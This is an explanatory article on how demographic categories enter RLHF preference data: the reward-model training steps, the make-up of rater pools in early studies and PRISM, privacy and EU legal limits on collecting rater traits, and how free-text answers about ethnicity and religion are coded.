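# Demographic categories and representation in the preference data behind reward models

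## What is preference data, and where do demographic categories enter it?

Preference data are records of which AI responses people liked better. A company that builds a language model, a program that generates text, shows a person two or more responses to the same request and stores the choice. Engineers then train a second program, the reward model, to give high scores to the kind of response people chose, and use those scores to adjust the language model. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) traces its modern form to a 2017 experiment in which people compared short stretches of play in Atari games. Researchers began applying it to language models in 2019, and it became widely known with the release of ChatGPT at the end of 2022.

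The people who make the choices are called raters, though many papers call them annotators or labelers. Raters are few compared with the model's users and may not resemble them. If women and men, or Muslims and atheists, tend to want different things from a chatbot, the make-up of the rater pool could affect the responses everyone gets. Checking this requires sorting people into demographic categories, which can happen at several points in the process.

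### One comparison, from prompt to policy

In an invented example, a user writes that their mother is ill and wants them to move back home, and asks what to do. A language model produces two responses. Response A weighs the user's career and suggests hiring help, while response B dwells on what children owe their parents and suggests going home. A rater reads both and picks B.

Many rating interfaces offer a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", sometimes with a midpoint for ties. Anthropic's early work used eight steps, which left no midpoint. Developers commonly reduce the rating to a choice between A and B before training, which discards the finer detail. The dataset then contains the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected response. As Lambert points out, the chosen response need not be correct, only preferred to the other response shown. The format does not require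 any information about the person who chose it.

When several raters judge the same pair, the developer may merge their answers. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) treats this merging as a separate step between collecting the ratings and training the reward model. Under majority rule, a six-to-four split for B enters the data only as a win for B.

Next comes the reward model, usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number, the score. To connect scores with choices, developers rely on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952. It assumes that each item in a contest has some positive strength p, and that A beats B with probability p_A / (p_A + p_B). Writing each strength as the exponential of a score r, and dividing through by p_A, gives the usual form:

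P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Suppose the reward model initially scores response A at 1.2 and response B at 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so A's chance of being preferred is 1/(1 + exp(−0.8)), or about 69%, and B's is about 31%. Only the difference matters, so scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would give the same probabilities.

But the rater picked B. Training tries to minimize the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the rater's actual choice. Here that is −ln(0.31), or about 1.17. If the rater had picked A, the loss would have been 0.37. Training therefore adjusts the reward model's parameters to raise B's score relative to A's, and the adjustment is larger the more probability the model had given to the rejected response. If the scores move to 0.9 for A and 0.7 for B, A's predicted chance of being picked drops to 55%.

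Each comparison moves the scores only slightly, but a real dataset contains many. If 69 of every 100 raters would choose A, the average loss is lowest when the gap between the scores is 0.8. The formula has no term for the rater, so the gap is the same whether all the raters were torn or a majority and a minority firmly disagreed.

The last stage adjusts the language model itself, which at this point goes by the name of the policy. The policy generates responses to a fresh set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the policy so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Pushed too far, this would exploit whatever the reward model happens to overrate. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, and the policy is tuned to maximize

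average reward − β × (distance from the starting model)

where the distance is a standard measure of how far two probability distributions differ (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) and the developer sets β. A large β keeps the policy close to where it began. A small one leaves more room to chase reward.

In this last stage, the reward model scores the responses in place of human raters. The rater's choice of B can therefore matter well beyond the case of the sick mother. It shifts the scores of other responses that weigh family duty against career, including responses to people whose families work quite differently from the rater's.

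Some developers skip the reward model and use Direct Preference Optimization, a 2023 method that trains the policy directly on the comparisons. Coyne says that almost all of his analysis of the raters' role also applies to this method, which seems right because it starts from the same human choices.

### How much of the feedback is still human

Language models now supply comparisons as well as human raters. In Constitutional AI, a method that Anthropic published in 2022, a language model receives two responses and a principle from a written list (the constitution), then picks the response that fits the principle better. Those picks train a reward model as human choices would. Much of the appeal is the lower cost. Lambert puts a single human comparison at a dollar or more in 2026, and one generated by a strong AI model at under a cent.

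Developers have nevertheless kept human raters. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published in June, reports that the company engages crowd workers for "preference selection," safety evaluation and adversarial testing. It also says that post-training, the stage that includes RLHF, aims to produce an assistant whose behavior matches the values in Claude's constitution. Anthropic's Transparency Hub (2026) states the same goal for Claude Sonnet 5.5, released in September, and lists synthetic data and user feedback among the material that may be used in training. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists human-preference data as part of the model's post-training dataset.

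The proportions are not public. According to Lambert, academic studies find that AI-generated preferences do about as well as human ones, yet the leading companies still treat their human data as a competitive advantage. His rule of thumb is that human preference data are noisy but have little bias, while AI-generated data have little noise but more bias. "Bias" here means systematic error of any kind, so the rule does not imply that human raters are fair to every demographic group. Written principles don't settle whose preferences count either, because somebody has to write them.

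### The rater, the person described and the user

A demographic category can apply to the rater, a person described in the prompt or response, or the model's user. Papers on "demographic bias" may be about any of these people, and it is not always obvious which.

For raters, the issue is representation. If the developer recorded the age of everyone who compared responses A and B, an analyst could check whether older raters chose B more often, and then whether the finished reward model predicts older raters' choices as accurately as younger raters' choices. This demographic information normally comes from a questionnaire, and without one the check is impossible.

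When the text describes a person, the demographic category comes from the wording. A prompt might ask for a reference letter for somebody named Emily, or mention that a job applicant is Muslim. An analyst can change only the name or religion and see whether the reward model's score changes. This test needs no information about the raters.

The user's demographic category is harder to determine, since few people state their ethnicity when they ask a chatbot for help. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) used names, which ChatGPT can store and reuse in later conversations. They replayed the first message of real chats under different user names and compared the responses. In one of their illustrations, users named Mary and John send the same question, and the chatbot advises Mary to become a nurse and John to become a doctor. A name is a rough proxy,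 and they acknowledge that nobody can reliably infer a person's demographic attributes from it.

The study, by researchers at OpenAI, calls fairness toward the user "first-person fairness". Most earlier research examined what the study calls "third-person fairness", which concerns people whom a system ranks or judges, for example in loan approval or criminal sentencing. A single conversation can involve both. In another of the study's examples, Lakisha asks a chatbot to help her write a reference letter for Emily, who wants a job at Harvard. Lakisha is the user and Emily is the person described. The rater, whose earlier choices helped to settle what a good letter looks like, is someone else, perhaps a contractor on another continent.

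A reward model can represent its raters fairly and still treat the people described in the text unfairly. Suppose a developer recruits 1,000 raters whose demographics match the national census and asks them to compare draft letters. For a candidate named Emily, 700 raters prefer the letter that calls her warm to the one that calls her brilliant. For a candidate named Greg, 700 prefer "brilliant". A reward model that fits these choices will score "warm" about 0.85 higher than "brilliant" for Emily (the logarithm of 0.7/0.3), and "brilliant" about 0.85 higher than "warm" for Greg. It reproduces the raters' preferences accurately, but it also rewards a stereotype about the candidates. If the developer forces the scores to ignore the candidate's name, Emily and Greg get equal treatment, but the reward model no longer matches the choices of a representative group. Conversely, a reward model trained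 only on the choices of young men from one city would not represent the population, but it might score Emily's and Greg's letters identically.

Eloundou and colleagues compared four language models before and after reinforcement learning and found that harmful stereotypes linked to the user's name were roughly 3 to 12 times weaker afterwards. This reduction is good for users, but it isn't evidence about whether the raters' preferences matched those of any wider public.

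In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Yang (2025) runs both kinds of test on the same seven reward models. One part compares the opinions the models favor with the answers that different demographic groups gave in American opinion surveys and in PRISM, a dataset that records raters' traits alongside their ratings. Yang stresses that these questions have no correct answer. Another part uses stereotype tests whose designers labeled the answers in advance. In one item, a Christian and a Muslim both flee the scene of a bombing, and the question is who probably planted the bomb. Without further information, the only defensible answer is that nobody can tell.

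Both parts bear on whether reward models are biased, but a good result on one does not make up for a bad result on the other. The survey respondents in the opinion test are also not the people whose choices trained the seven reward models, so a poor match with Hindu respondents, for example, would not show that Hindus were missing from the rater pool.

### Representative and diverse samples

Claims about rater pools also often confuse representative samples with diverse ones. A representative sample has the same make-up as a stated population, while a diverse sample only needs to include people from many groups. Suppose that 2% of a country's adults are Muslim and a developer wants 500 raters. A representative sample would contain about ten Muslims, which is too few to learn much about what Muslims prefer. Recruiting 100 Muslims among the 500 would teach the developer much more, but a simple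 average over the whole pool would then give their answers ten times the weight that their share of the population warrants.

The better sample depends on the purpose. Eloundou and colleagues needed to know whether people agreed with an AI model's judgments about stereotypes, so they recruited a diverse pool, balanced by gender for the labels about gender and by racial identity for the labels about race. Balancing the pool this way gives each group a substantial share of it, but does not match the proportions of a national population.

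Whether a pool of raters is "representative" depends on which population it is compared with and on which traits. A pool that matches American adults does not match the users of a chatbot used in dozens of countries. A pool that matches its target population on age and gender may still differ greatly from it on religion.

Coyne argues that whether a rating task needs a representative sample depends on the raters' job. If they are applying the designers' own standards to more cases than the designers have time for, the best raters are those who reproduce the designers' judgments. If they are checking facts, expertise matters most. Representativeness becomes important when the ratings are supposed to reveal what a community thinks, and Coyne considers it essential when raters have the authority to decide, on the public's behalf, how the system should behave. A company that hires raters to apply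 its designers' standards and then describes its model as reflecting "human preferences" is treating those raters as if they had done one of the other jobs.

OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) introduced InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The company explained that it had chosen raters for their performance on a screening test about sensitive prompts, and acknowledged that this did not guarantee a match with the preferences of any broader group. It also asked raters who had produced none of the training data to judge the results, and they preferred InstructGPT's responses about as often as the original raters had. This makes it unlikely that the model had merely learned the quirks of a few individuals. However, the new raters came from the same two suppliers, Scale AI and Upwork, so their agreement is weak evidence about the preferences of people whom those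 companies do not reach.

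## Who supplies the ratings, and why is so little recorded about them?

OpenAI employed 40 raters for InstructGPT, and 19 of them answered a survey about their backgrounds. Such limited records are fairly typical of early RLHF work. When Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) compared their own raters with earlier ones in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, they found demographic figures for five well-known studies, and the figures for three of these covered fewer than 30 people.

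### The early pools

Two of the five studies came from OpenAI. One was InstructGPT, and the other was a 2020 project, led by Nisan Stiennon, that trained a model to summarize text. Two more came from Anthropic in 2022. In one, led by Yuntao Bai, raters compared the responses of a chatbot meant to be helpful and harmless. In the other, participants tried to provoke a chatbot into harmful behavior. The fifth was DeepMind's work on the chatbot Sparrow. The table below shows Kirk and colleagues' figures for these pools, with PRISM in the last row.

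| Rater pool | People who gave demographic answers | Living in the US | White | University degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summaries | 21 | 60% | 43% | 85% |
| OpenAI, InstructGPT | 19 of 40 | 17% | 32% | 89% |
| Anthropic, helpful and harmless chatbot | 28 | 100% | 68% | 71% |
| Anthropic, adversarial testing | 115 of 324 | 100% | 82% | 64% |
| DeepMind, Sparrow | 533 | 0% (all in the UK) | 81% | 100% |
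| PRISM | 1,500 | 26% | 65% | 59% |

The 28 people in Anthropic's chatbot study were only part of the workforce, but they contributed more than 80% of the feedback. If they shared that work equally, each supplied about 3% of the dataset. Nineteen were white, one was Black, one was Hispanic or Latino, and nobody was over 54. For practical purposes, one person's preferences were the only Black American contribution to most of the data.

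Of the InstructGPT raters who answered a demographic survey, 58% identified as Asian, and more lived in the Philippines or in Bangladesh than in the United States. This doesn't fit the common picture of early RLHF as the work of white Americans. But the published figure of 32% white covers only the 19 raters who answered, six of whom were white. Another 21 didn't answer. If none of them was white, the share among all 40 raters was 15%, and if all of them were, it was 68%.

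The comparison has no row for religion, so an analyst cannot tell from it whether any Muslims or evangelical Christians contributed to the early preference data. It does have a row for sexual orientation, which three of the five early studies recorded and PRISM did not.

### How PRISM recruited and described its raters

Kirk and colleagues built PRISM to connect every rating to a profile of the person who gave it. They recruited 1,500 people in late 2023 through Prolific, a website where researchers hire participants, and offered £9 an hour for a task that took about 70 minutes.

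Participants first completed a survey covering age, gender, ethnicity, religion, education, employment, marital status, English proficiency, country of birth and country of residence. Every question had a "Prefer not to say" option. People described their ethnicity and religion in their own words, and the researchers later sorted these answers into groups. The survey also asked what participants valued in life and how they thought an AI model should behave.

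Then 1,396 of them talked to language models. Each was asked to have six conversations: two about anything, two about something that mattered to their values, and two about something controversial in their community or country. Up to four models answered the opening message. The participant rated each response on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the software stored as a score from 1 to 100. The highest-scoring model continued the conversation and gave two responses at each later turn. This produced 8,011 conversations with 21 models and 68,371 scored responses.

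The slider also records how strongly people felt. If one rater scores two responses 90 and 20 and another scores them 61 and 58, both results reduce to "A beat B", but the original scores show that the first rater had a much stronger preference. However, Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that people use sliders differently, so one participant's 80 may be another's 60. They write that, in hindsight, it might have been better to make participants rank the responses, or to collect both rankings and ratings.

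Nobody told the participants what a good response was. They gave their own opinions, so by Coyne's account the make-up of the pool matters.

Prolific could supply samples matched to the census on age, ethnicity and gender for the US and the UK, and PRISM has 386 people from the American study and 341 from the British one. The match was imperfect, and the researchers partly corrected for it afterwards. No such service existed for other countries, so the team opened a separate study in each country with enough eligible workers, limited each to 100 places, and balanced men and women where it could. South Africa contributed 88 people, New Zealand 77 and Mexico 69.

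PRISM is therefore representative, in the sense defined in the previous section, of two countries and on three traits, which do not include religion. The sample is otherwise diverse, though less so by country of residence than by country of birth. Participants were born in 75 countries but lived in 38, and 42% were born in the US or the UK. Nine were born in India and four in China, but no participant lived in either country.

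Much of this comes from the platform. About 100,000 Prolific workers passed the screening, which required fluent English and living in their country of birth. Roughly 70% of them lived in the US or the UK. Every eligible worker in Africa lived in South Africa, so a quota could not have brought in people from Nigeria or Egypt.

The screening rule about birthplace was sensibly meant to stop expatriates from standing in for the countries they had moved to. But it also screened out immigrants, who make up a large part of some religious and ethnic minorities in Western countries. The rule missed 179 participants who lived outside their country of birth, and the team kept them.

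The resulting pool is 65% white, 59% hold a university degree, and 59% speak English as a first language. Half of the participants (762) were non-religious and 487 were Christian. There were 42 Jewish participants, 31 Muslims and 5 Hindus. Having more Jews than Muslims is odd for a global sample, and is probably again due to recruitment, because 47 of the 50 participants born in the Middle East were born in Israel.

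These problems don't make PRISM a poor dataset. Kirk and colleagues list nearly all of them themselves, which they could do only because they had asked raters about their demographics. It is quite possible that the rater pools behind commercial models are at least as skewed and that nobody has measured the skew.

### Other datasets, and what developers disclose

Most public collections of preference data contain less information about the people who supplied the ratings. Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare models and vote, has gathered many votes, but Kirk and colleagues describe its users as a narrow community that favors coding and practical tasks, and its data do not include demographic profiles. Contributors to OpenConvos can choose to add demographic details, but those who do may differ from those who don't.

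DICES provides demographic information on several raters for each conversation, so people from different groups judge the same text. In PRISM, participants chose their own topics. If older participants gave lower scores than younger ones, they might have had different taste in responses, or they might have asked about elections while the younger ones asked about recipes. Having everyone rate the same conversation rules out the second explanation, but it also means that the researchers decide what the conversations are about, and a minority's own concerns may never come up. Kirk and colleagues designed PRISM to see what people would bring to a chatbot unprompted, and they admit that this makes controlled comparisons harder.

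In a 2021 collection of ratings of offensive online comments, five American raters judged each comment, and each rater judged about 20. Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023) describe the collection in *When the Majority is Wrong* and use it in the experiments discussed below. The raters reported their race, gender, education, political leaning and LGBT status, and whether they were parents. On religion, they reported only how important it was to them, so a devout Muslim and a devout Christian would give the same answer.

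Because each project chooses its own questions, an analyst cannot simply pool the datasets to make up for small groups. For example, they could not add to PRISM's 31 Muslims from a dataset that recorded only whether faith matters to its raters.

Even less is published about the commercial pools. The Anthropic system card and Google DeepMind model card mentioned earlier confirm that both companies use human feedback, but neither reports how many raters there were, where they lived, what share were women, or how many were Hindu. Anthropic's 2022 table of 28 people was crude, but it at least allowed critics to object that only one of them was Black.

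Some of the information about raters may be missing for practical or commercial reasons. Training doesn't require it, so engineers don't need to record details such as age. When an outside supplier recruits the raters, the developer may never have had their details. Lambert says companies regard their human data as a competitive advantage, which gives them little reason to describe how they got it.

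### What it costs to know more

Cost is a weak excuse for recording so little about raters. Kirk and colleagues report that recruiting all 1,500 PRISM participants cost about £14,850, which is just under £10 each, or about 22 pence per scored response. The demographic questions took up only part of one survey within a 70-minute task. For a company that already pays raters by the hour, adding ten questions would cost little.

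Finding members of small groups costs more. Suppose that 2% of a platform's workers are Muslim. A developer who wants 100 Muslim raters would have to screen about 5,000 workers. If the screening question takes a minute, screening at PRISM's rate of pay would add £750 to the £1,050 that the 100 raters would earn for a 70-minute task. The extra expense might deter a graduate student, but it would be negligible for a company that trains frontier models.

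These sums leave out the researchers' time, which probably cost more. PRISM needed ethics approval, a custom-built interface and manual sorting of several hundred self-descriptions. Kirk and colleagues note that Gemini, Claude 3 and Llama 3 were all released after data collection had begun. They suggest that the cost and inconvenience of working with people make it tempting to simulate the answers with a language model instead.

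Some raters are also not available through a platform at any price. Reaching people who speak little English, or who don't do online piecework, means working through other organizations and in other languages, which is expensive. But this is a recruitment expense, so it does not explain why a developer would fail to ask the raters it has already hired about their demographics.

### Rare combinations and re-identification

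Privacy is a better reason for caution, particularly about publishing the data. Even with names removed, the combination of ordinary traits in a detailed profile can single out one person.

PRISM sorts people into six age bands, three genders, eight ethnic groups, eleven religious groups and 38 countries of residence, leaving aside those who preferred not to answer. That makes about 60,000 combinations for 1,500 people, so most are empty and many of the others must contain a single person. Education, employment and marital status divide people further. One trait is sometimes enough to single someone out, as with the only participant who lives in Iceland.

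Fleisig and colleagues had the same problem with the data on offensive comments. The records had no ID numbers for the raters, so the team used each person's full set of answers instead. This identified raters almost as well as ID numbers would have, since fewer than 9% of the distinct sets of answers belonged to more than one rater.

A rater whose combination of traits is unique in a dataset may still be hard to identify, because many people outside the dataset may share those traits. A 30-year-old white Christian electrician from Ohio may be the only one in the sample, but an outsider could not tell which of the many such electricians in Ohio took part. A 60-year-old Sikh widow in a small European country would be easier to identify, because few people in the population share her traits. The danger is therefore greatest for members of small groups, whose preferences are also the hardest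 to study without detailed records.

Re-identification could also expose sensitive information. PRISM's conversations include views on abortion, religion and immigration, and accounts of disputes at work and intimate relationships. Someone who recognized a colleague's profile could read what that colleague had told a chatbot. Kirk and colleagues replaced identities with numeric codes, searched the text for personal details and banned re-identification attempts in the terms of use, but they warn that the risk remains. The ban can deter an honest researcher, but it offers little protection against an abusive relative or a hostile government. Fleisig and colleagues add that members of seriously persecuted groups may not be safe identifying themselves to a rating project at all.

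A developer could avoid most of this risk by collecting the traits, keeping individual records private and publishing only totals for large groups. Those totals would show whether women or older people were badly underrepresented. They would show less about the smallest groups, which would have to be left out because a table reporting one Sikh rater in Iceland reveals nearly as much as the original record. But privacy cannot justify publishing nothing, and the early developers released tables for pools of 19 and 28 raters.

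### What European law allows

Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, forbids collecting or otherwise processing certain sensitive data about identifiable people unless an exception applies. The notes in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a* list these "special categories", which include racial or ethnic origin, religious or philosophical beliefs, political opinions, health, and sex life or sexual orientation.

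Article 9 of the GDPR covers data on ethnicity and religion but not on gender or age, so a cautious company lawyer could approve questions about age and gender and strike out the others. The ordinary rules of the GDPR would still cover the answers.

Article 9 covers rater data if somebody can identify the rater. One of its exceptions is explicit consent, which suits rating projects because they can ask the raters directly. PRISM's consent form stated that participants' demographic answers could identify them, that the researchers would publish the data without names, and that participants had 14 days to withdraw it. Consent is less straightforward for a company. Raters who depend on the work may not feel free to refuse, and deleting a rater's record does not remove that person's influence from a reward model already trained on it.

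The GDPR generally does not apply when an American company hires raters who live in the United States, as Anthropic did in 2022, so it can't account for gaps in the records of entirely American rater pools.

Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act of 2024 originally contained another exception, which allowed providers of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring or education, to process special categories of data to detect and correct bias. This exception would not usually have covered the reward model behind a general-purpose chatbot.

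The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, deleted Article 10(5) and inserted a wider Article 4a. The change took effect on 27 July 2026, according to *Rewriting the rules of AI*, an analysis by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Article 4a keeps the permission for high-risk systems and extends it to the providers and deployers (the organizations that use a system) of "other AI systems and models". That wording is broad enough to include a reward model, and nothing in the article limits whose data the developer may examine, so on its face it can cover data on raters' ethnicity or religion.

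It helps only if the processing is strictly necessary to detect or correct a bias that is likely to endanger health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a law firm's summary, the European Commission had proposed a looser test of necessity, but the Council and the Parliament insisted on the stricter one. The regulation's example is a tool that assesses applications for public permits, where bias hurts the applicants. It is much less clear that anyone's fundamental rights are at stake when a reward model predicts Hindu raters' choices less accurately than Christian raters'. A developer would have a stronger case if it could connect the raters' choices to worse treatment of Hindu users.

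The conditions also make this kind of work difficult. The developer must explain why synthetic or anonymized data would not be enough. It must not give other parties access to the sensitive data, so it could not rely on Article 4a to publish a dataset like PRISM. That restriction also seems to cause problems for any arrangement in which a supplier questions the raters and passes on their answers. The developer must delete the data once it has corrected the bias, so it could not reuse the same records to test next year's model. Article 4a also does not require developers to look for bias in general-purpose models, so a company can choose not to collect information about its raters' religion.

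These conditions apply only when a project relies on the permission in Article 4a. A project with valid explicit consent under the GDPR should not need that permission, so consent remains the more practical basis for open research.

A separate set of amendments, not yet law, would change the GDPR itself. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced on 21 October that the member states had agreed on a position. Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, reports that the Parliament will probably settle its own position in February 2027, after which the two sides must negotiate. The Council's text would permit special categories of data in AI training only where they appear incidentally. The Commission's original draft, as quoted by CED (2026), the European dentists' association, would also have required developers to take measures to avoid collecting such data. The Council's exception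 would not cover a questionnaire that asks raters for their religion, because that is deliberate collection.

Another part of the Council's position might matter more. As Cornelißen describes it, data stored under a code instead of a name would not count as personal data for a recipient who cannot work out who the person is. A supplier might then pass coded rater profiles to a developer with fewer restrictions. But if a rare combination of traits let the developer recognize a rater, such as the one Icelandic participant, the developer would still be handling personal data.

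### Asking fewer questions

If long profiles are risky and legally awkward, researchers can try to find out which questions are worth asking. Fleisig and colleagues did this with the ratings of offensive comments. They trained a language model to predict the score, from 0 (not at all offensive) to 4 (very offensive), that a particular rater would give a comment. The model received the comment and a short description of the rater in ordinary English. They measured its accuracy by the average gap between the predicted and actual scores.

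With the comment alone, the average error was 0.88 points. Adding either the rater's full demographic profile or their answers to a survey about online life, such as whether they had ever been a target of toxic comments, reduced it to 0.79. Adding both reduced it to 0.69.

The researchers then looked for a shorter list of features by adding one at a time, choosing those that helped the most. They kept three: the rater's race, whether the rater thought toxic posts were a problem, and which kinds of social media the rater used. A model with only these three features had an error of 0.79, the same as the model with the full demographic profile.

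This result is useful but easy to overstate. The three features matched the demographic profile, but demographics and survey answers combined did considerably better. The three features delivered about half of the available improvement over the model that had no information about the rater, which had an error of 0.88. Several single features, including gender, gave errors of around 1.0, which is worse than that baseline. A useless feature should not raise the error that much, so some of the differences between these models probably come from the training rather than the features.

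The short list also still contains race, a special category under the GDPR, so the project remains subject to Article 9 even though the list drops several intrusive questions, such as those about sexual orientation.

The same three features may not work for preference data. Someone's opinion of toxic posts is an obvious clue to how they will rate offensive comments, but it may reveal very little about whether they want a chatbot to recommend moving home to care for a sick mother. A short question about family duty might be more informative there than race or age, but researchers would have to test it on ratings of AI responses, preferably outside the United States.

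Predicting individual raters' judgments is only one use for demographic data. A developer with that goal can drop any question that doesn't improve the predictions, but checking whether a reward model serves Muslims as well as Christians requires knowing which raters are Muslim, even if religion adds nothing to average accuracy. Fleisig and colleagues suggest that indirect questions could give partial information about a group without marking any individual as a member, much as a person's choice of social media hints at their age. They also warn that such substitutes can introduce distortions of their own. If a group makes up 2% of raters, even a fairly good substitute would mostly flag people outside it. In a pool of 1,000 raters that included 20 Muslims, a substitute that classified 90% of Muslims and 90% of everyone else correctly would flag 18 Muslims and 98 others.

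## How do answers about gender, ethnicity and religion become categories?

PRISM participants typed a few words about their religion instead of ticking a box. The research team later grouped these answers and counted 31 participants as Muslim. This step, called category coding, assigns each answer about identity one of a fixed set of labels. Every comparison between groups of raters depends on it, including any test of whether a reward model serves one group worse than another.

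### From typed answers to labels in PRISM

Kirk and colleagues let participants describe their ethnicity and religion in their own words because they saw no obvious list of options that would suit a global survey. The 1,500 participants gave 264 different answers about ethnicity and 137 about religion. These were too many for most statistical analyses, so the team sorted them into broader groups.

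GPT-4-turbo, an OpenAI language model, first sorted the answers into categories, and it made some mistakes. For example, when somebody gave their ethnicity as "american", it returned "white", although the answer states a nationality and not a race. Kirk and colleagues see this as a reason to be cautious about replacing human raters with language models.

Two authors then checked the labels independently and discussed any disagreements. For ethnicity, they could also use the answers many participants had given to an optional screening question on Prolific, the recruitment site, which offers a short list of ethnic groups. They reviewed 343 distinct combinations of typed and screening answers. If the typed answer was ambiguous, such as "american", they used the screening answer, or recorded "Prefer not to say" if there was none. For religion, they had only the typed answer.

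The coders agreed on 94% of the ethnicity cases and 96% of the religion cases, and they settled the remaining 20 ethnicity cases and 5 religion cases by discussion. These rates count distinct answers rather than people, and the most common answers, such as "white", are the easiest to code. The disputed answers were probably unusual ones that only one or two people gave. If one person gave each disputed ethnicity answer, those 20 people would be little more than 1% of the participants, but they would outnumber either the 14 whom PRISM lists as Middle Eastern or Arab or the 8 it lists as Indigenous. The 5 disputed religion answers match the number of participants listed as Hindu. The coding can therefore be reliable for the sample as a whole but unreliable for the smallest groups. Agreement also doesn't prove that the labels are right, because both coders belonged to the same team, started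 from the same machine-made labels and did not go back to the participants.

Gender was a multiple-choice question. Participants could pick male, female or "Non-binary / third gender", decline to answer, or describe themselves in their own words. Only three people described themselves. One complained about "wokery" and added that he was male, so the team recorded him as male. The team moved self-descriptions into a standard category only when they were this clear, and otherwise recorded "Prefer not to say" to avoid overriding the person's own account.

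That caution is understandable, but it means "Prefer not to say" covers both people who declined to answer and people whose answers the coders could not classify. This hardly matters for gender, where only four people have the label and at most two of them can have described themselves. For ethnicity, 86 people have it, whereas one person withheld their age and 23 withheld their marital status. Ethnicity may be a more sensitive question, but some of the 86 may have typed "american" or something equally hard to classify. Treating them all as refusals could overestimate how reluctant people are to state their ethnicity, and deleting them could exclude people who gave an answer.

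A separate label for answers that the coders could not classify would have taken almost no effort to add. Kirk and colleagues published the typed answers alongside the labels and encourage other researchers to devise categories that suit their own questions. Those researchers can therefore identify the unclassifiable answers themselves.

### Three people, coded

An invented example shows how the rules work. Dana, who lives in Ohio, selects "Female" for her gender, and types "American" for her ethnicity and "Jewish, but an atheist" for her religion. She skipped Prolific's screening question about ethnicity, which is optional and serves another purpose, so the coders record her ethnicity as "Prefer not to say". If she had told Prolific that she was Black, they would have recorded her as Black.

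For religion, Dana counts as Jewish. The coders generally put anyone who mentioned a religion in that religion's category, whether they believed in it or only belonged to it by family or culture. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty and cite research suggesting that the difference between believing and belonging matters for trust and altruism. Another reasonable rule would count Dana among the 762 non-religious participants. Moving a few atheists like Dana would have little effect on the average preferences of a group that large, but could noticeably change those of PRISM's 42 Jews.

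Karim, from Manchester, selects "Male" and types "British Moroccan" and "Muslim". His religion is easy to categorise. For his ethnicity, the coders would have to decide whether "Moroccan" names an ethnic group or only a country. They tried to follow common usage, so they would probably choose "Middle Eastern / Arab". This may be wrong, because many Moroccans are Amazigh (Berber) and do not consider themselves Arab.

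The third participant, Alex, lives in Auckland and chooses to self-describe under gender, typing "still working it out". That fits no option, so Alex's gender becomes "Prefer not to say", even though Alex did answer the question. Alex's ethnicity, "Māori and Scottish", becomes "Mixed", a group of 68 people. Under religion, Alex types "none, but I believe in something". This doesn't mention a particular religion, so the coders could reasonably choose either "Non-religious" or "Spiritual", which has only 18 people.

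Dana and Alex both answered every question, and each ended up with a "Prefer not to say" in their record.

### Typing an answer or choosing from a list

Free text lets people use their own terms, but some answers will be unusable. In a 2020 experiment described in *Who Are You?* (Keeter, Brown and Popky, 2024), Pew Research Center, a US polling organization, asked Americans to describe their race and ethnicity in their own words. Pew could match 79% of respondents to the traditional census categories. 18% left the question blank, 3% protested or gave an irrelevant answer such as "Taxpayer", and 1% wrote "American".

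PRISM had a smaller share of participants under "Prefer not to say" for ethnicity, at about 6%. But it could fall back on screening answers, and its participants had signed up for a longer paid task, so the smaller share does not show that its question was better.

Closed lists are quicker to analyze and make it easier to compare a sample with national statistics. Pew asks about race the same way the US census does because it uses census figures to weight its samples. But people have to fit themselves into the listed options, and changing those options can change the results considerably.

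Until 2007, Pew's standard religion question had no option for people without a religion, who had to volunteer this to the interviewer. About 12% did so in 2006. Pew then added "atheist", "agnostic" and "nothing in particular", along with "Hindu" and "Buddhist", and the unaffiliated share rose to 16%. Keeter and colleagues infer that some people are only loosely attached to the religion they grew up in and will choose a secular label if offered one.

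PRISM's general rule would count somebody who types "agnostic, raised Catholic" as Christian, because the answer mentions a religion. On Pew's form, the same person would choose between "Roman Catholic" and "agnostic", and might well choose the second. Neither method is wrong, but an analyst shouldn't treat the two Christian shares as measures of the same thing.

Pew's list now has eleven options, which cover 97% of Americans according to the corrected web version of Pew Research Center's *Who Are You?*. The options are Protestant, Roman Catholic, Orthodox Christian, Mormon, Jewish, Muslim, Buddhist, Hindu and three secular answers. Members of other faiths write in an answer.

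The list suits the United States, where most people with a religion are Christian. It separates Catholics from Protestants but not Sunni from Shia Muslims, because a typical American sample contains too few Muslims to divide. A pollster in Iraq would need to divide Muslims rather than Christians. PRISM's grouped version has only one Christian category, so its 487 Christians could include Chilean Pentecostals, Polish Catholics and South African Anglicans. Anyone who wants to separate them has to use the typed answers, which may not be specific enough.

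Pollsters also combine answers into categories that respondents never see. In Pew's reports, a "White evangelical Protestant" is someone who separately said that they were white, non-Hispanic, Protestant, and born-again or evangelical. This combination predicts voting very well in the US, but it is less clear that it would predict what someone wants from a chatbot.

### Official lists of race and ethnicity

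American surveys mostly take their racial categories from Statistical Policy Directive No. 15, a federal standard set by the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB). The Congressional Research Service's *Revisions to Statistical Policy Directive No. 15* (2026) traces its history. The 1977 version listed four races (American Indian or Alaskan Native, Asian or Pacific Islander, Black, and White) and separately classified people as Hispanic or non-Hispanic. In 1997 OMB split Asians from Pacific Islanders and made people's own answers the preferred source.

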